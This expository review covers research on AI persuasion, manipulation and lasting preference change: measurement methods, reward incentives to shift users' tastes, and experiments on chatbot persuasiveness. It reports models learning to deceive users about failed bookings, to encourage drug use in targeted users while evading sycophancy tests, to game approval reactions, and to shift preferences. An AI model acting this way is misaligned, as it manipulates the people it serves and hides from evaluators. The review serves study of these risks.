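# Can language models change what people want? The evidence on AI persuasion and lasting preference change

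## What it means to change a preference, and how the change is measured

AI persuasion is influence that a computer program exerts, usually in conversation, on what people believe, want or do. The programs covered here are large language models, which learn to write fluent replies from large amounts of text, and the chatbots that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Political scientists, psychologists and AI developers have run experiments to find out whether such conversations change people, and for how long.

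Suppose a woman rates, from 0 to 100, how much she agrees that the government should pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions attached. She answers 40. A chatbot then argues for the policy for ten minutes, and she answers 52. She may have changed her mind, or she may have given the answer that seemed polite. If she did change her mind, the cause may have been the chatbot or the second chance to think about the question. The change may also be temporary, and she may answer 40 again next month.

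### Belief, attitude, preference and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a basic income would make people work less. An attitude is how far she favours or opposes something. A preference is what she would choose, or wants more of, and behaviour is what she does. The main distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is between views, which include opinions, beliefs and attitudes, and preferences, which are the options a person favours among alternatives. A person's attitude can change while her preference stays the same. For example, she might rate a basic income ten points higher than before but still rank it below a tax cut.

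Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both a stated preference and a choice in one experiment. Participants read about two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and rated their preference between them on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated it again after talking with a chatbot that favoured one of the two. Then they decided whether to give up part of their bonus payment for a trial supply they believed was real.

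Researchers mostly treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude between one survey and the next, according to *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that such changes predict behavior. In the second of its two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition, with name and email address, by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

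Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and all eight raised signing by similar amounts (between 16.2 and 23.7 points), which leaves little variation to correlate with. A more telling result is that attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. So the chatbot probably produced much of the extra signing by getting people to act on a preference they already had, rather than by changing what they wanted.

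Some psychologists divide preference further, into "liking" (how pleasant an experience is) and "wanting" (the drive to seek it out again). People can keep wanting something even as they come to like it less. For this reason, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured the two separately in a month-long trial of chatbots that varied in how much they behaved like a friend (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

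### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The person can, at least in theory, resist it. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish persuasion from coercion, which uses threats or other irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

They divide persuasion into two kinds by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Real conversations often mix the two kinds. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good medical evidence while also shaming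 a client about his body.

This leads to a distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Influence does process harm when the way it works damages a person's ability to decide for herself, whatever she ends up deciding. It does outcome harm when its consequences are harmful. If a chatbot gives someone excellent reasons to eat better and he then develops an eating disorder, that is outcome harm without process harm. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with made-up statistics does process harm, even though the outcome may be good.

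*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation and sorted the existing ones by four criteria: whether the system's training rewards it for changing people, whether it acts on something like a plan to do so, whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harms her. The third criterion matters most for interpreting the experiments. In overt persuasion the chatbot openly argues for a position, while in covert persuasion it slips arguments into conversations about other things. A definition based on awareness counts covert persuasion as manipulation even when the arguments are true and fair, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they have not noticed. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, whether such a case is manipulation depends on whether hiding the purpose counts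 as misrepresentation.

Good arguments and tricks can both shift someone's rating, so Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and how much participants changed. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused part of the change. It is only a proxy for outcome harm, since it would be unethical for an experiment to try to seriously harm participants.

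### From two averages to an effect

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign 500 to a treated group and 500 to a control group. The treated group talks with a chatbot that argues for a basic income, while the control group talks with a chatbot about gardening. Everyone rates basic income from 0 to 100 after the conversation and again a month later.

| | Treated mean | Control mean | Effect in scale points | Effect in SDs |
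|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0.32 |
| One month later | 53.2 | 50 | 3.2 | 0.13 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Researchers include a control group because people change anyway, for example because they read the news or think harder the second time. Since this happens in both groups, subtracting one mean from the other removes it, and the remaining 8 points are the immediate effect of the conversation.

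The size of an effect depends on what the control group did. If the control group had read a leaflet in favour of a basic income and averaged 55, the same conversation would have shown an effect of 3 points, and the experiment would have measured how much more persuasive the chatbot was than a leaflet. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar control, a set of cards slanted towards one option, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat in their contest between AI and expert humans. Their effect sizes therefore have different baselines and are not directly comparable.

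Researchers use different scales, so they often convert effects into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how much people's answers vary. If the SD is 25 points, an 8-point effect is 8/25, or 0.32 SD. But in a group of people who mostly agree, with an SD of 15 points, the same effect would be 0.53 SD.

The remaining share is the later effect divided by the immediate one, so an effect that falls from 8 points to 3.2 has a remaining share of 40%. This figure means little unless we know how much time passed between the two measurements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size.

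Remaining shares are also much less certain than they look. With 500 people in each group, each difference in the table has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The 8-point difference is therefore clearly above zero, but the 3.2-point difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and the true remaining share could be anywhere from almost zero to about three-quarters. Researchers can narrow these margins by also asking the question before the conversation and adjusting for each person's first answer. Asking twice could make people stick to that answer, but Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varied whether people were asked beforehand in six classic experiments with 13,163 participants and concluded that asking twice is better for most survey experiments.

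An effect of 8 points is a change in the average rating, so it doesn't show how many people switched sides. If ratings in the example follow a bell curve around 50 and the conversation raises everyone's rating by 8, only those who began between 42 and 50 cross the middle, about 13% of the group. If everyone began between 0 and 40, the same shift would move nobody across. The average would also rise by 8 if 8 people in every 100 went from 0 to 100 and the other 92 didn't change. Many papers report movement on a 0 to 100 scale in "percentage points", which makes it easier to mistake the effect for the share of people who switched. "Scale points" is a safer term.

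Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report one result in several units in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One overt conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The effect looks larger as a vote shift partly because they counted neutral answers as votes against, so a small step from "neutral" to mild support counted as a changed vote.

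In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who at first opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it. That figure includes anyone who would have switched sides without any persuasion, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect alone.

### The weaknesses of self-report

Nearly all these numbers are self-reports, and participants may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. The risk seems serious here, since a participant who rates a policy, hears a chatbot argue for it and rates it again can easily guess what the study is testing.

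The evidence suggests that participants who guess a study's purpose distort its results less than one would expect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted to participants in 11 standard tasks which answer the researchers wanted. They used the responses to estimate limits on how far such pressure could distort a result, and these limits averaged 0.13 SD. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling them the hypothesis did not alter the effects. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the likely impact limited.

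So demand effects probably do not explain an effect of 0.32 SD, though they could be much larger than one of 0.03. This is less certain for chatbot studies, because these tests did not involve a chatbot that had just argued with the participant for ten minutes, and participants may agree with one out of politeness.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that people are unlikely to keep giving a polite answer for months, so a lasting effect is hard to attribute to demand effects. This is a fair argument, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted in their data. Some of the 11 points that faded may never have been a change of mind.

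People can also misreport their behaviour. *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a 2025 field experiment during the 2024 US elections, checked participants' answers against official voting records and found that 28% said they had voted when they had not. The treatment had nearly the same effects on these people as on those who reported accurately, so the comparison between groups is probably much more reliable than the raw answers.

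Dropout can also bias the result, even in a randomized trial. Suppose that in the invented trial, 100 of the 500 treated people found the chatbot irritating, still averaged 45 a month later, and ignored the follow-up survey. The 400 who replied would average 55.25. The effect would appear to be 5.25 points, and the share remaining would appear to be 66% when it was really 40%. Real trials lose people at about this rate: 2,566 of the 3,160 participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment completed the final survey, and 89% and 87% finished Kirk and colleagues' two trials. Researchers check whether the groups lost people equally, give more weight to respondents who resemble those who left, or recalculate the effect using pessimistic assumptions about those who left. Equal losses are a good sign, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

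Most participants come from online panels and are paid to take part, so they give a chatbot attention it might not get otherwise. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it happens, but not how often one would happen. Measuring that would require trials of ordinary use.

A newer worry is that some survey participants are chatbots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 panel companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a panel company with an interest in the result, paid for the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not let them test the detector.

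### Activations and directions

Some researchers also look inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called its activations. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list it receives, so information from early layers can carry through to later ones.

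Such a list can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many recognisable concepts correspond to directions in that space. *From Weights to Activations*, a 2026 paper on altering models in this way, gives examples ranging from sentiment to political ideology. To estimate how strongly a concept is present, researchers project the activation onto the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes this step. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which indicates a strong presence, and the activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, which indicates none.

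A common way to find a direction is to collect texts that show a trait and texts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the trait is flattery, the result points from plain replies towards flattering ones. If the flattering examples also happen to be longer, the direction will partly track length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination. Some concepts may also lack a direction of their own. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some features are roughly linear from the strong hypothesis that nearly all are. It also notes that directions can drift from layer to layer and rarely separate cleanly. The weak hypothesis is enough for most practical purposes.

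White-box methods use a model's internal numbers, called activations, as well as its text. They use directions in the activations in two ways, as probes and as steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations, such as whether the model is trying to persuade. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model is writing, to strengthen or weaken a trait in its replies. Kirk and colleagues preferred steering to written instructions because it let them adjust the strength of a trait in small steps, and because participants were less likely to undo it with their own instructions. They still needed random assignment, repeated questions and participants who came back to measure the chatbot's effect on people.

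## Theory and simulation: why training on approval could reward changing the user

Developers train many AI systems to win people's approval. They typically train recommender systems, which pick the videos, songs or posts a user sees, to increase engagement such as clicks or watch time. Chatbots learn partly from ratings of their replies. Either kind of system can raise its score by getting better at giving people what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

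The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Much of the argument depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count in training.

### A worked example

Suppose a music assistant serves a man who likes obscure jazz. It earns 5 points for each session in which it plays what he asks for. It could instead spend one session steering him towards chart pop, earning 0 points for that session. After that he likes pop, which is easy to supply, and every later session earns 8. Over T sessions, playing what he asks for earns 5T points and shifting his tastes earns 8(T − 1). But a session of pop is worth only 2 points by his original tastes.

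| Sessions (T) | Serve him as asked | Shift his tastes, scored by his tastes at the time | Shift his tastes, scored by his original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 | 18 |

Shifting the user's tastes produces a net gain only from the third session, so training that optimizes only one session ahead gives no incentive to do it. If sessions are scored by the user's original tastes, shifting them never produces a net gain, however many sessions there are.

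The result also depends on how easily his tastes change and how long the change lasts. If the coaxing takes ten unrewarded sessions, changing his tastes gives a higher total than playing jazz only from the 27th session. If his liking for pop wears off after one session, the assistant has to keep renewing it and averages 4 points a session, which is worse than playing jazz. If the liking lasts two sessions, the average is 5.3, which is better than playing jazz. How long persuasion lasts therefore affects the incentive to persuade as well as the harm.

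### Recommender systems that move tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such shifts before releasing a new recommender. A company sees only what users choose, not their preferences, so the researchers assumed that users are more likely to pick an item the better it matches their current preferences. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each recording ten rounds of what a user saw and chose. The network predicted the user's next preferences and was scored on how likely those preferences made the user's actual next choice, given that assumption.

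The trained network can also estimate how the new recommender would change people's preferences. It predicts a user's preferences, simulates a choice from what the new recommender would show, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process.

The researchers named some "safe shifts" and treated large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad shift. These baselines include the user's initial preferences and a "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would have moved if the recommender had shown items at random, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. For the items a user chose under the new recommender, they compared the value under his actual preferences with the value under each baseline. In the music example, this is the gap between 8 and 2.

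They tested four recommenders on simulated users. Two optimized only one step ahead, and two used reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. One of each kind was penalized for departing from the safe shifts.

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
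| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but with items that had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted one shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalised recommenders scored well in the last two columns, as expected, because the researchers trained them on the sum of all three columns. The loss of engagement from the penalty is more informative, at about 30% for the long-horizon recommender.

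The researchers also designed the simulation so that there was an incentive to change users' preferences. Simulated users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and they chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which made high engagement easier to get. The experiment therefore shows that a long-horizon learner can find this kind of incentive when it exists, but not that it exists with real users.

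I would worry more about the network's errors.

When the researchers trained the unpenalised long-horizon recommender against the network instead of the simulated users, the network estimated its total across the three measures at 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36. The network still ranked it well below the penalised version, but this large overestimate was for the recommender that a company would most need to detect.

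### When the reward function itself changes

The 2022 work left open whose preferences should do the scoring. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, took up that question formally. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function R. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how he judges outcomes, including his preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Over H steps, a designer could then maximise any of these sums:

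- **Current preferences:** the sum of R_θt, where the person's state at step t scores that step.
- **Initial preferences:** the sum of R_θ0, where his state at the start scores every step.
- **Final preferences:** the sum of R_θH, where his state at the end scores every step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob now rates each exposure at −100, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob holds at that step, converting him earns more total reward than leaving him alone from the third step on, just as in the music example. The paper proves a more general result for a simplified case with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return to the first. If the long-run average reward after the shift is higher than the best average without it, shifting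 the person is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss happens only once.

Rewarding the system according to the user's final preferences is worse still. Once converted, Bob approves of his own conversion, so the system is rewarded for converting him even if it optimizes only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

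Rewarding the system for satisfying Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him, but it also discourages letting him change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he has doubts. This approach can also reward pushing someone into a life that makes him unhappy. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one.

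The paper considers five other objectives, which also have problems. Scoring by the preferences people would have developed without the system gives up on helping them develop better ones. Forbidding the system to change how preferences would have evolved often leaves it unable to do anything. Looking only one step ahead makes the system less capable and still rewards tricks like clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. A longer horizon helps here because it counts the lost trust. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires someone to defend that choice. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

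These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the system knows people's reward functions and how they change. Real systems would have to estimate both, which makes the problem harder.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played users and gave Llama's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

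Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. In the therapy-style conversations, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage harm, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) showed no difference between this model and the original.

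Adding safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Most of these results do not show preference change. In the therapy conversations, the user already wants the drug, and the model learns to approve. The closest case is a set of conversations with users who are undecided about something risky, such as trying smoking. Users who went ahead had a good time and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore did not properly test the prediction that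 longer horizons reward changing the user.

Methods for training over several turns have developed since then. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards each reply according to its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on whole conversations with a model trained to imitate users.

A longer horizon can also reduce deception if the reward is right. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model talk to another, for example as a seller describing a house to a buyer, and measured how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. Models given harmless-looking instructions were deceptive in about 26% of turns. Training over whole conversations to keep the listener's beliefs accurate produced a model that was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-trained models.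 But this method needs a known truth, such as whether the house has a garage, and there is none for whether someone should prefer jazz to pop.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on a simulated audience's preferences among sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, the headline 189% increase, but fell in the other's. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so some of the gain in appeal carried over from simulation. El and Zou did not test whether these single messages changed anyone's tastes.

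Simulated users are also imperfect stand-ins for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that chatbots were more sycophantic than the humans they talked to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. In conversations with humans, sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other at the next turn, whereas chatbots became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so. Such errors could accumulate over long conversations, where the theory most needs testing.

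Theory and simulation show an incentive to change users, and that models can learn to exploit similar incentives, but they don't show an effect on people. Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data or training, or because it learns another strategy. The incentive is also weak if the system has little power to change people.

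### Do developers train over long enough horizons?

One objection is that most chatbot training covers too short a period for this to matter. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes the usual method as asking people which of two replies is better within a single session. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) likewise finds that existing reinforcement learning for language models counts only immediate preferences. In the music example, this is training with T = 1, where changing the man's tastes brings no reward.

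I think this is a good objection to the idea that today's chatbots have learned long campaigns of persuasion.

It is weaker against short-term tricks, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to lie and flatter in conversations of one or two turns. Short-term ratings favour comfort over long-term benefit and can overestimate how much people will like a chatbot later, so *Long-term Measurements* recommends training on data about how users change over longer periods. If the reward still comes from users' approval at the time, such training could create the missing incentive to change users, because a longer horizon gives the system more opportunity to increase its reward by doing so.

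Companies also have reason to care about longer periods, because they want users to come back. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to replies. They chose this signal partly because it predicted retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with the strongest training got 28% more hearts than the baseline.

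The training also made replies more bubbly and lowered scores for helpfulness and safety, and putting too much weight on hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is direct evidence that a company has trained a chatbot on real users' approval and that the chatbot learned to exploit it. But the training rewarded reactions to individual replies, and the link between hearts and retention is only a correlation. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to model, which supports the objection.

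Retention could still shape a chatbot without being used directly in training. If a company tests several versions and keeps the one that brings the most people back after two weeks, it selects for whatever has that effect, including any change in users' tastes. This selection can favor effects that take up to two weeks to appear, even though each version may have learned only from single replies. The strength of this pressure depends on how many versions the company compares and how much they differ.

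### Which changes are legitimate?

Avoiding all influence would be a poor goal, since people use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change. The mathematics alone is also not enough to identify the bad cases. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the same influence on Bob can seem desirable if every number in his example stays the same but the story about what the system shows him is different.

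One approach is to judge a change by its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions change over time. An AI should follow someone's new answer if she changed it because she thought more carefully, but arguably not if she changed it because she ignored some of the information. This fits the earlier distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but a system would need to know why she changed her answer, and a record of her choices rarely shows that.

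In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may like a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how they change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning but resent the same change if it comes from manipulation. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticise the "natural shifts" baseline, because it penalises changes that users would welcome. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

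This gives a sensible answer in the music example. The coaxing session helps the man if he has always wanted to like pop so that he can share it with his daughter, even though his original tastes rate pop at only 2, but not if he would be dismayed to lose interest in jazz. The 2024 formal model cannot express this difference directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not changes in preferences. The paper lists this as a limitation.

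Meta-preferences can change too, and Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might shift them first to make the later change look legitimate. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this harder, but how much harder is unknown. Asking for consent can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. They regard some influence as unavoidable and want it limited, including by requiring that people endorse the change on reflection and that the system not manipulate them.

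The timing of the question matters for the same reason. Asking only beforehand may preserve a view the person would have outgrown, while asking only afterwards may collect approval that the system itself produced. Requiring approval both times would guard against the second problem, but would also rule out changes that people come to value only after they happen, such as a taste for music they never expected to like.

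## Experiments with one persuasive conversation

Training can only reward a system for changing people if the system can change them. Researchers have mostly measured this ability as in the basic income example, by asking people to rate a policy before and after one conversation with a model that argues for one side, and comparing them with a control group that doesn't hear the argument.

The largest set of these experiments is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people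 who initially disagreed.

The preprint lists 76,977 participants, as did the article in *Science* when it was first published. The corrected figure is 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom had more than one conversation. That is fewer people than is usually quoted, but still many more than in the other experiments described here.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the effect.

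| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 |
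| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The paper reports that conversation was more persuasive than a written message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although its own figures imply 48% for GPT-4o. Either way, a message that takes about a minute to read produces most of the effect of a conversation.

The figure for computation comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in computation added a clear 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation. Among models whose final training was done by companies, the gain was 0.32 points and indistinguishable from zero. The later stages of training seem to matter more than computation. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version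 by 8.6, though the two are thought to be the same size. Gaining that much from computation would take roughly a hundredfold increase, according to the fitted line. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the second model chose the one with the highest predicted effect. This system selects directly for opinion change, unlike the simulations described earlier, which rewarded models for approval. This method raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so controls on the largest commercial models would not stop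 someone from building a persuasive chatbot. Training Llama to imitate the most persuasive past conversations had no clear effect on its persuasiveness.

The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive options. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

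### Differences between models, and a comparison with adverts

A 9-point effect is hard to judge without a comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts in two experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments covered two American policies: a $15 federal minimum wage, and lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants.

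In the experiment on college fees, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points. A 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same side raised it by 13.5 points. In the experiment on the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against the increase had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers had to estimate its effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of people.

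These figures are changes in the share of supporters, with neutral answers counted as non-support, so they can't be compared with the scale points in the previous table. The comparison with a one-minute video also favours the chatbots, because the typical conversation, with 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, takes considerably longer. Election experiments summarised in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* also found that chatbots had larger effects on people's choice of candidate than video adverts usually have.

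Models from different companies ranked in a fairly consistent order of persuasiveness. In the second experiment, run in November 2025, the average effect was 18.7 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for xAI's Grok 4. The margins of error are wide enough that the true order of neighbouring models could easily be the reverse. The gap between Claude and Grok is more reliable because it appeared on both policies and in both experiments.

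The chatbots were also about twice as effective when they argued for these policies as when they argued against them. Each participant talked with a chatbot that opposed her own view, so opponents of a policy heard the arguments for it and supporters heard the arguments against it. The opponents may have been easier to move, so the result doesn't show that models are better at making left-wing arguments.

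### Models against people

Early studies found little evidence that models were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies.

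Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2026. Their four experiments compared recent models with 295 human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Some persuaders were members of the public, while others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, debated at world championships or worked as professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the best performers could win £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

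Across the first two experiments, the models moved people by 13.9 points on average, 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did. In the third experiment, the models moved people 5.9 points more than 19 canvassers did, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Persuaders of the same kind differed little from one another, and no individual did better than the AI.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still fell short by 4.1 points.

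Better models are probably part of the reason these results differ from the meta-analysis. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. Chen and Kalla's group found no clear difference between a chatbot and an advert in an earlier experiment, but did find a difference in a similar setting with newer models.

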